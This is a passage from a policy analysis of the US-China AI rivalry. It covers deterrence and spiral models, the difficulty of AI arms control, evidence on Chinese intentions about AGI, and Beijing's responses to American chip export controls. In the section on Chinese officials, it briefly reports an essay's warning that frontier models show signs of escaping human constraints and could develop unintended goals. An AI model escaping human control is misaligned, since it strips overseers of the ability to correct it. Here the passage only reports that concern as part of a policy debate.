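A government might still start a war over a capability that does not exist. Karl Mueller, who contributed another of the five papers, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how soon it arrives or what it can do. He cites Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders could feel similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in AI. They might instead be content to let Americans build AGI first and then put it to better use themselves, or they might doubt that Washington would control a system built by a private company.

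Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, through protection, concealment and spare capacity. It requires investment up front, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Denial can also include striking the attacker's capabilities first, which could start the war it was meant to prevent.

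Punishment may be cheaper for a country that already has powerful armed forces, but retaliating only against the attacker's AI projects may not be enough to deter an attack. A country that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its weaker AI sector to destroy the leader's. Covert attacks are even harder to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

Reassurance, such as transparency or shared technology, makes peace look more attractive. Mueller expects foreign governments to trust actions more than words and to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. Racing hard may make a country look threatening, but he warns that restraint may not improve its reputation much.

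Mueller argues that a government does not have to choose between firmness and restraint. A potential attacker compares the likely results of attacking with those of leaving things alone, so a threat that makes attack look worse can work alongside an assurance that makes peace look better. This is Schelling's point that a threat needs an assurance, extended to a whole strategy. Some measures, such as better ways to identify who carried out a cyberattack, help a country defend itself without doing much to threaten anyone. Other measures conflict, since a state cannot protect its data centres as much as possible while also keeping them vulnerable to reassure its rival.

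RAND researchers have since developed parts of this approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI sector resilient enough to deter conflict and keep progressing. It draws on changes that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

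This puts them at odds with supporters of MAIM, who worry that a heavily protected project could achieve dominance. Protecting data centres is fairly harmless if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, since no project inside them could disarm a rival. But if superintelligence would be decisive, rivals would have the most reason to fear a project that nobody could stop.

Mueller also advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's power to transform war if its rival is insecure about it. By this standard, it is a mistake for Washington to claim that AGI gives a decisive advantage, even if the claim is true. But AI companies, which use such claims to attract investment, shape what people believe about AGI more than the government does.

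### Would faster progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the long approach to AGI, when states do not know what their rivals can do or how they would respond to pressure. She draws on Jervis's account of the security dilemma and attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons. She proposes moving faster and more openly. Governments would publish test results and let others see roughly how much computing power they were using, without revealing everything about their systems.

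Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to simulate a blockade or sanctions and see how the other side might react. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on which moves were dangerous.

Kreps accepts the spiral model's mechanism, fear under uncertainty, but not the idea that slowing down is the way to ease that fear. However, most of the benefit she describes seems to come from openness, and a government could be open about a slow programme. Speed may even make openness harder. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may put itself at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage is greater in a close race.

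Clear information may also alarm a rival. If China could see that an American company was months away from automating its research, it would have a better idea of when to attack. Openness reassures a rival only if it reveals something reassuring, such as a small lead or strict limits on military use.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and another contributor, argues that speed itself is the danger. He says companies used to hold models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to being right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and going faster would shorten it only slightly while leaving less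 time for safety.

### Why military and civilian AI look alike

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that openness about AI is hard to arrange because AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's civilian and military uses look nearly identical and it is widespread in both the economy and the armed forces. The same software can coordinate delivery drones or a swarm of attack drones. To check that a country was keeping to a limit, inspectors might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how it uses them, which would reveal military weaknesses and trade secrets.

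Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because nuclear technology was located in a few specialised facilities, so an inspector at a nuclear power station learned little about the host country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Their argument also helps to explain why intentions are so hard to read. A state that seeks only security can sometimes prove it by buying weapons that are useful only for defence. With AI, it would buy much the same chips and train much the same models as an expansionist state. Restraint therefore reassures an adversary less than the spiral model's remedy requires. The deterrence model's assumption that the adversary understands the defender's peaceful aims also fails, since China cannot inspect an American data centre and see that it is only for self-defence.

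Vaynman and Volpe think governments can partly restore the distinction between military and civilian technology. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had put missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack and kept space rockets above ground, so outsiders could easily tell the two apart. This difference helped arms control, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose. For AI, Vaynman and Volpe suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on separate hardware or follow special safety rules. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets.

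Watermarking might work for drones and targeting software, but a watermark identifies only declared military systems and cannot show that an unmarked civilian model will stay civilian. The proposal is weakest for AGI, because an ordinary commercial project could produce the system that others fear. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time, which leaves out the case where one side gains a decisive lead.

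### A race without a finish line

Vaynman and Volpe describe AGI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, a comparison some Chinese texts also make. Such a technology becomes valuable as factories, armies, schools and households learn to use it. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) objects to comparisons with the Manhattan Project or the moon landing because AI "is not a discrete project with a clear endpoint".

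Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tended to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, since AI is not a specific weapon, although countries could still have an arms race in its military uses. Hatz thinks the nuclear comparison is still useful, partly because it shows which policies are unlikely to work for AI.

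Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a competition is only a "race" if it has a defined goal. A decisive advantage would provide one, but without such an advantage they cannot see what the goal would be, just as "there is no GDP race". In that case, a country that fell behind could catch up, and the leader could not dominate all the others together.

On this view, as on Fearon's, coming second does no permanent harm, which weakens both arguments about AGI. Amodei's trade-off between safety and the American lead might also be less severe. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, sees AI competition partly as a marathon to accumulate net benefits, the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. In that marathon, preventing accidents is a way to get ahead.

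Countries can still have reason to compete over a general-purpose technology. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, agrees that AI is not a class of weapons but concludes that countries are in an industrial contest over inputs. It argues that China, which is behind in advanced models and hardware, would gain if everyone else slowed down. Without a finish line, there is also no obvious date for ending export controls. The rivalry could be less frantic than a race to superintelligence and last much longer.

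The comparison with electricity is weakest if AI can improve itself, which electricity could not do. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to turn a small lead into an enormous one. That could make it possible to win a competition that previously had no end point. Even then, an army could not use a new weapon as soon as AI had designed it, as Fearon points out and Bauschard's drone example suggests. A rival could use the delay to respond, though it would have less time if AI also sped up the factories.

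## Whether China wants dominance and believes AGI is decisive

China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, wrote in the state newspaper *People's Daily* that AI was a transformative technology like the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer. If China's leaders believe this, they have little reason to think that whoever builds AGI first will control everyone else, though they could still want to dominate other countries by other means.

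What a government wants and what it believes about AGI can vary separately, but arguments about China often conflate them. Beijing could want dominance without believing that AGI is decisive, so its low spending on AGI doesn't show that its intentions are mild, as some people conclude. For the same reason, wanting to displace the United States wouldn't mean that Beijing must be racing to AGI, as others conclude.

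| | Believes AGI is decisive | Doubts that AGI is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Security seeker | Fears an American lead, and races unless it trusts Washington to hold back | Uses AI for growth and defence, with no special fear of coming second |
| Expansionist state | Tries to build AGI first and exploits American restraint | Seeks power through trade, technology exports or conventional force |

A government that doubts AGI would give a decisive advantage is not tempted to seek dominance by building it first. It only has to fear what Americans who believe in that advantage might do. If China has these doubts, an American slowdown on AGI is less risky, because China is not trying hard to build AGI first. Selling China advanced chips could still be a mistake, since an expansionist China could use them to build ordinary weapons.

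The Chinese government's anger over export controls is weak evidence that it believes AGI is decisive, because a government that wanted chips only for factories and hospitals would be angry too.

### AI as an economic tool

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out its AI+ initiative in 2025. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig 2026) describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. Transformer points out that the initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems.

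Despite this omission, Chinese scientists can work towards AGI under the initiative because it also covers automated research and development. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that state-backed laboratories already justify AGI research by interpreting AI+ creatively.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress adopted in March 2026, carries more authority. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In an English translation of the *15th Five Year Plan*, the mention is a closing clause, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in a sentence about encouraging AI agents, robotics and similar technologies. The chapters on AI are mostly about data, computing power and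 practical uses such as crop breeding, medical diagnosis and running the electricity grid.

In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Johanna Costigan notes that the Chinese government's work report for 2026 does not mention AGI. She infers that officials think AGI is worth exploring over several years but not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

Translators disagree even about the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence". According to Costigan and Transformer, it carries less weight than "AGI" does in English. Qian accepts that reading for official documents from 2017 but not for the new plan, whose drafters treat general-purpose large models as a separate subject in the sentence after the one that uses the term. Qian is probably right about what the phrase now means, but "exploring" is still a cautious word compared with others in the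 plan. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who also contributed to the DigiChina forum, observes that the drafters call for one AI effort after another to "accelerate".

There is also no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI programme would need. The Five-Year Plan includes a national network for pooling computing power, but Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that it sends work to underused data centres to keep scarce hardware from sitting idle. Training a frontier model usually takes many closely connected chips, so scattered data centres are poorly suited to it. The plan's feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters are more relevant. If Beijing built such a cluster and reserved it for one or two laboratories,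 the case that it is not racing would be much weaker.

Chinese laboratories also have less money. Transformer reports that Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while OpenAI received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. This compares only two companies, and fundraising totals exclude what a firm like Alibaba spends on AI from its own revenue. Low spending also reflects what China can afford and which chips it can buy. A government short of advanced chips might concentrate on practical uses whether or not it thought AGI was decisive.

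Evidence about China's president, Xi Jinping, is more direct but second-hand. In Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), a collection of expert interviews, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that Xi sees AI as helping a huge number of industries. Sheehan thinks that Americans, unlike China's political leaders, ask whether each advance means AGI is close. But he also says that AI is "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most.

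### Who talks about AGI in China

Some people in China now describe AI in terms closer to those Americans use, but the boldest statements tend to come from people with the least authority over policy.

In July 2026, Huang Ping, a public policy scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (Shenzhen), called the AI contest with the United States a "knockout game" and warned that China could lose its technological sovereignty and national security (Zhou, 2026, *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*). This is about as close as any of these speakers comes to a decisive-advantage claim. But Huang published it on his own institute's social media account while arguing for more open-source AI and new ways of funding talent, and a frightening account of defeat helps that argument.

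Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, is better known abroad but does not make policy either. ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) quotes him telling a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". A security-seeking state and an expansionist one could both say this. Gao also suggested that China's control of rare earths could stop Washington from turning advances in AI into military power, so he does not seem to think that AI alone is decisive.

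The heads of AI companies have more influence, because they decide what their laboratories build. In January 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next. The speakers included leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May investor meeting at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, showed a strong commitment to building AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

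Laboratories are also automating their own work. According to Qian, MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code. At the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute, an AI system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither organisation called this recursive self-improvement, American laboratories' term for AI that builds better AI.

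A September 2026 article on Chinese laboratories in The Wire China calls it a misconception that Beijing's focus on economic uses means China is not serious about AGI. A year earlier, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke had argued in the same publication that China was not racing. Both articles could be right, since companies can pursue AGI without the state making it a national goal.

People can also believe in AGI without believing that it is decisive. Many of the Chinese scientists whom Qian discusses expect AGI to need "embodiment", meaning that AI learns by acting in the physical world through robots. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, thinks AI will improve itself beyond what humans have taught it, but through many rounds of feedback from real-world use. This would be slower than an intelligence explosion inside a data centre, and it would favour a country with many factories and robots. If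 AGI develops this way, the sudden jump needed for a decisive military advantage is much less likely.

Chorzempa thinks Chinese firms are serious about AGI, and considers himself an outlier for thinking so, but he tells Thompson that they still see themselves as fast followers. They expect American companies to do the hard work on alignment and security and plan to build on it, so they do not think coming second is fatal. Jacquesthibs has a similar impression, that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

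### What officials say

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has far more authority than Huang or Gao. In September 2026, the finance portal JRJ published long extracts from Chen's essay on six risks of AI (金融界, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战*, 2026). Chen wants China to "seize the initiative" while guarding against the dangers, and writes that whoever uses algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. This has the same form as a decisive-advantage claim, but it concerns the kind of military AI that armies already use, and holding the initiative in battle is much less than imposing terms on a nuclear-armed rival.

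Chen does worry about a foreign monopoly on AI, but describes the harm as broken supply chains and lopsided industrial development. The first risk on Chen's list is that hostile forces will use fake videos and automated accounts to undermine the political system. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) likewise portrays a government more worried about people using AI to tear society apart than about AI escaping control.

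But that second worry has grown more prominent. A Chinese government safety framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Then, on 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan (青原, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 2026).

Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals humans did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage eleven days later (求是网, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, 2026), so it was probably not an editorial oversight.

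The essay is still far from a new policy. Jacquesthibs notes that it may express only the journal's own view, and that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The warning takes up one sentence, after longer passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control but does not call for slowing down. The essay recommends that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which suggests that Qing Yuan probably does not expect an intelligence explosion soon.

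Qing Yuan also does not claim that the first country to build AGI will rule the others. The essay opens by describing AI as a strategic technology reshaping the international balance of power, which is close to what President Trump wrote in the American AI Action Plan. But the essay lists the intelligence explosion among dangers that cross borders and that no country can manage alone. A country that believes this has a lower payoff for racing in the earlier game.

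The same belief could later lead Chinese leaders to a more dangerous conclusion, because anyone who accepts that AI can rapidly improve itself may then ask what happens if one country keeps control of the result. Chinese readers can already find the American answer in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, a column by 余华莘 (Yu Huashen, 2026) on the Sina Finance website. The August column summarised Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, including its predictions of an intelligence explosion and a contest between nations.

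Xi has spoken more conventionally. In the passages that Qing Yuan quotes from a July 2026 speech, he said that AI offered huge opportunities but also posed challenges for governance, and that it should promote common prosperity and security. The evidence as a whole suggests that China's top leaders consider AI extremely important to national power but have not concluded that AGI is decisive. This conclusion is better supported for 2025 than for the end of 2026.

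### Does Beijing see itself as expansionist?

For Van Evera, the most important question about a rival is whether it has large aims beyond those it declares. China's declared aims for AI are already ambitious. The Five-Year Plan calls for China to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", and Chorzempa quotes its call to win the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. According to Janes, the plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, autonomous systems and networks. China has helped set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which could give it more influence over international rules.

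None of this shows that China wants the "run-the-table dominance" that Chhabra described to the Senate. A state that feared American pressure would also want its own chips, a modern army and a say in the rules. American officials use the word "dominance" openly, while Chinese officials avoid it. That may reflect different aims, or only different official styles.

Some Chinese scholars are less guarded. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di prefers practical "AI plus" systems to speculative breakthroughs towards AGI, and thinks the American boom resembles the dot-com bubble. But Di also compares China's open-source models to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which China would build dominance from the edges by drawing in foreign developers and poorer countries. Di's argument combines a wish for dominance with no belief that AGI will deliver it, the combination people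 most often forget. American restraint on AGI would do little to encourage this strategy, which China might still be able to pursue even if America had a large lead in AGI.

Van Evera's conditions also include how the rival sees itself. In public, Chinese officials present their country as the injured party. Chen complains that certain countries invoke national security to keep technology from others. Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of repeatedly imposing export controls and forming small exclusive clubs, and objects to any state putting its own security above others'.

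If Chinese leaders sincerely believe these complaints, China could be a security seeker or, like Wilhelm's Germany, an aggressor that sees itself as a victim. Firmness is risky in both cases. It is safer if the complaints are only propaganda. Officials would write much the same essays either way, so the essays don't show whether the complaints are sincere.

### Why Taiwan complicates the answer

Taiwan governs itself, but Beijing considers it part of China and insists on eventual unification. China's Five-Year Plan, a programme for national development, has a chapter on the issue. Beijing would see gaining control of Taiwan as restoring Chinese territory, while Taiwan's government and Washington would see taking the island by force as aggression.

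China therefore has at least one aim beyond keeping what it already holds, and might well exploit American restraint to achieve it. China states this aim openly, so it isn't evidence that China has others. Britain and France learned in the 1930s that a government can keep making demands while calling each one its last, but China may have only one major territorial demand.

Van Evera's conditions conflict in the case of Taiwan. Chinese leaders probably see their claim to the island as legitimate, so they would infer relatively little about American weakness elsewhere from an American retreat there. But if China captured TSMC's Taiwanese chip factories in working order and could keep them supplied, it would gain a highly cumulative resource. Both are doubtful, since the factories depend on foreign equipment and expertise.

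The deterrence model might fit Taiwan better than it fits AI. Washington could threaten severe retaliation for an invasion and still treat China as a security seeker on AGI. This division works only if AGI is not decisive. If it is, whoever builds it first also decides what happens to Taiwan, so even a government that wanted only the island would have a strong reason to race. Huang warns that falling behind in AI could shift leverage across the Taiwan Strait.

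### What public texts cannot show

A government with a secret AGI programme would not announce it in a five-year plan. Suppose analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that China has such a programme. They also think documents as cautious as the current ones would be 90 per cent likely if the programme exists and 95 per cent likely if it does not. Reading the documents lowers their estimate only to about 19 per cent.

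Analysts who want to know whether China is racing would learn more from its chips, electricity and leading researchers than from another close reading of the word "exploring". Suppose analysts checking this physical evidence would have a 30 per cent chance of missing a secret programme, and a 95 per cent chance of correctly finding nothing if there were none. Finding no sign of a programme would then lower the estimated probability that one exists from 20 per cent to about 7. These figures are invented, and the drop would be smaller if Beijing could hide the work inside ordinary commercial data centres.

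Outsiders can detect data centres more easily than they can tell what China's leaders privately believe. Qian reports that Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi. China's leaders have therefore heard from someone who takes AGI seriously, but this doesn't show whether he persuaded them or whether anyone mentioned a decisive advantage. If Xi changed his mind, outsiders might not find out until China had started to redirect money and chips.

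Beijing may also not know exactly what its own companies are building. Qian warns that Chinese laboratories could develop self-improving AI without using the term, because automating code and research is useful. China could then come close to AGI without its leaders deciding to race.

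## How China has reacted to American firmness

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, long enough to compare China's behaviour with what each model predicts. Chinese officials condemn nearly every American restriction in similar terms, so their statements are weak evidence for either model. Better evidence comes from what the state paid for, banned or withheld after the restrictions.

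### The chip controls of October 2022

On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Earlier governments had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan expected about 80 per cent of American success to depend on 20 per cent of technologies, and counted computing, including AI, among the most important (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He was describing a general technological lead, and ChatGPT had not yet appeared, so this was not a decisive-advantage claim.

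On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips, make its own and build supercomputers. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), a law firm's summary, describes the rules as a new approach to "technology containment" that Sullivan had previewed. A week earlier, Tarun Chhabra, then a White House official and later Anthropic's witness in the Senate, had also explained the strategy in a public discussion at Brookings (2022). Beijing therefore had good reason to see the controls as part of a plan. Because American claims and controls have usually arrived together, nobody can tell from the record which of them China was reacting to.

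China's first responses were slow and fairly narrow. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by Micron, an American company, and in July it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, would require licences. None of this looks like panic. But China also made no concessions, which the deterrence model predicts a rival would make if it believed the threat.

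### Money that China was already spending

If the controls frightened China into a spiral, China should also have spent more on chips. It did, but it had wanted its own chips long before Sullivan spoke. In 2014 the government set up a national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund. According to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*, the aim was to raise self-sufficiency in chips to 40 per cent in 2020 and 70 per cent in 2025. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, also promoted chips, and the State Council's 2017 AI plan set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030.

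More spending after 2022 is evidence of a spiral only if it exceeds what China would have spent anyway. The Big Fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase in 2014, 204 billion in its second in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in 2024. The second phase was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the same growth rate would have brought the third to about 300 billion yuan. The actual figure was roughly 15 per cent higher than that.

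That change is small, and two points are too few to establish a trend. China had also missed its 40 per cent target by a wide margin, which gave it a reason to spend more whatever Washington did. But American firmness began before 2022. In April 2018, the first Trump administration cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American technology and nearly bankrupted it. The second phase of the fund may have been partly a reaction to that, in which case the calculation understates the effect of American pressure.

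There is somewhat better evidence that the controls changed the direction of Chinese policy. In September 2026, the authorities published a five-year plan for electronics manufacturing that puts "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first. Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) cites analysts who see a move from piecemeal fixes to rebuilding the whole industry. The newspaper is state-owned, and its analysts have reason to make the plan sound bold, but the change makes sense because most Chinese companies could buy advanced foreign chips before the controls and had little reason to put up with worse domestic ones. Huawei has since tried to rebuild the entire supply chain, as The Cairo Review describes.

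Other investors have backed smaller funds. In June, Cao (2026) reported in *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* that chip companies had formed a fund of 3.91 billion yuan as American curbs tightened. Li (2026) reported in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* that in July the insurer China Life committed almost all the money for another fund of 5 billion yuan. Together the two funds come to less than 3 per cent of the Big Fund's third phase.

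The Big Fund also became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). The fund seems to have swapped a stake in a SMIC subsidiary for shares in the parent company, so the deal is better evidence of state ownership than of new spending.

The controls probably made China pursue self-reliance harder, which partly fits the spiral model. But a country that loses its supplier will look for another whether or not it is frightened. A spiral in Van Evera's sense would require American pressure to have widened China's aims or made it more willing to fight for the aims it already has, and a new chip factory is weak evidence of either.

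A surge in military AI would be stronger evidence. China's military was already interested in AI before the controls, and its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. The current plans for "intelligentised" warfare therefore continue an older policy. Beijing does not publish a budget for military AI, so outsiders can't easily tell whether spending accelerated after 2022. The state has not pooled its laboratories' computing power.

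### Have the controls slowed China down?

Supporters of firmness sometimes cite slower Chinese progress as a success. Slower progress would support the deterrence model only if China chose to slow down, rather than being forced to by a lack of chips.

It is hard to establish whether the controls have slowed China at all. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months while the controls were in force. So they did not stop China from catching up on the tests in question. They may still have slowed it, but nobody can observe how fast China would have advanced if it had been able to buy all the chips it wanted.

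The controls also had gaps. In early 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide access to AI chips, and it did not replace the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Smugglers took others into China. Supporters of firmness can reasonably say that Washington has never tried it properly. But the gaps also weaken the case against the spiral model, because China had less reason to be alarmed when it could rent the chips abroad.

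The chip shortage seems to have affected how Chinese companies compete. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would not make sense for Chinese laboratories, with fewer advanced chips and less capital, to bet everything on AGI and ever-larger amounts of computing power. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says they are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI, partly because of such constraints and partly because Beijing wants them to. If Ng is right, the export controls have discouraged the AGI race that Americans fear by making it impractical for China. China could still join that race once it had enough chips of its own.

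### The call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-like AGI programme. The Commission only advises Congress, so the recommendation changed no rules and spent no money. That should have made it a good test of how China reacts to a claim with no action behind it. But on 2 December, less than two weeks later, the Biden administration extended its blacklist across China's chip supply chain and restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

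The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Most observers saw the ban as retaliation for the new chip controls, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), which carries a Voice of America report. Only the timing connects the ban to the recommendation.

China also registered a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, in January 2025. The fund is weak evidence that the Commission set off a spiral, because governments rarely assemble that much money in two months, and part of it came from the third phase of the Big Fund, which China had set up the previous May. The fund was also meant for investing in companies, which is a poor way to organise a secret race to AGI.

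The State Council's main AI initiative of 2025 left out AGI, and the Five-Year Plan gave it a cautious clause 16 months after the recommendation. A government that saw the recommendation as a threat to its survival might have gathered its best researchers and chips into one programme. China most likely followed its own course. It may have ignored the Commission or been waiting to see whether Congress would fund the project. Beijing would have behaved much the same either way, but waiting would be less reassuring.

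### The Action Plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about "global dominance". Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference at the time. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said the line made things very hard for people in China trying to argue for safety guardrails.

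This remark is the most direct evidence that American statements affected a Chinese debate, and it matches the spiral model's prediction about what people inside China would say. But it is a single remark from an unnamed participant, made public by a critic of the race narrative. The participant may have been right about the difficulty but exaggerated its cause to an American visitor.

The remark concerns regulation, which most arguments about a spiral treat as secondary to spending and weapons. Abiri argues that fear of losing the race weakens support for regulation in both countries, because each government comes to see safety rules as a handicap. American claims could therefore make AI more dangerous even if they didn't lead China to spend more on AGI. The Action Plan may have weakened the Chinese advocates of guardrails, but the Communist Party's theory journal still published its warning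 about AI escaping human control 16 months later.

China's official moves that summer are poor evidence for either model. On 26 July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation at the Shanghai conference. Officials had almost certainly prepared the proposal before the Action Plan came out, though it looked like a reply. The State Council published its AI+ initiative in August, but the government had been using that name since March 2024. While Washington was talking about dominance, it was also loosening its controls on one of Nvidia's chips, so China was regaining access to American hardware.

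### Retaliation in kind

China has reacted most clearly through trade. The table pairs China's main measures since late 2023 with the American moves that came shortly before them.

| Date | American move | Chinese measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on AI chips | Export permits for graphite |
| December 2024 | Wider controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States |
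| April 2025 | Tariffs on most trading partners | Controls on seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extension of export curbs to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Broader controls on rare earths |
| June 2026 | Longer Pentagon list of companies it links to China's military | Ban on exports of dual-use items to ten American companies, and on government purchases from 46 |
| August 2026 | Curbs on Chinese technology, mostly by the telecoms regulator | Stricter reviews of drone exports, sanctions on six American entities and a security review of imported printers and copiers |

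The link to American firmness is much easier to show here than for the chip funds, because China acted within days in several cases and its officials often named the American measure they were answering. China could not plausibly have been planning the same steps since 2014. The tactic is older, since China reportedly held up rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010.

The spiral model predicts retaliation, but most of these measures look more like bargaining than fear. China tends to copy the American move, answering one list of banned companies with another. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) describes the June measures as largely symbolic. The purchasing ban covered subsidiaries of Lockheed Martin and other American arms makers, which depended little on sales to the Chinese government. The export ban was more pointed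 because it included MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States and is central to American hopes of depending less on China.

In August, China's commerce ministry called its countermeasures "overall restrained" and warned that more would follow if Washington continued, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). A government that expected AGI to be decisive would have little reason to conduct a security review of photocopiers, as China did. Half of the American moves in the table concerned tariffs, military suppliers or telecoms, so China's replies to them are weak evidence about AI.

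Both governments keep acquiring new ways to hurt each other, which fits the spiral model better. China did not require export licences for gallium until 2023. Washington and Beijing suspended some of their restrictions after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, but China kept its general licensing system for critical minerals. It can tighten that system whenever it likes, and American companies have to plan for that.

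Beijing may also have learned that firmness works. After it broadened its rare-earth controls in October 2025, Washington suspended its new rule on subsidiaries as part of the truce. Chinese officials who believe in something like the deterrence model could take this as proof that the United States behaves better when China refuses to yield.

### The November 2026 curbs

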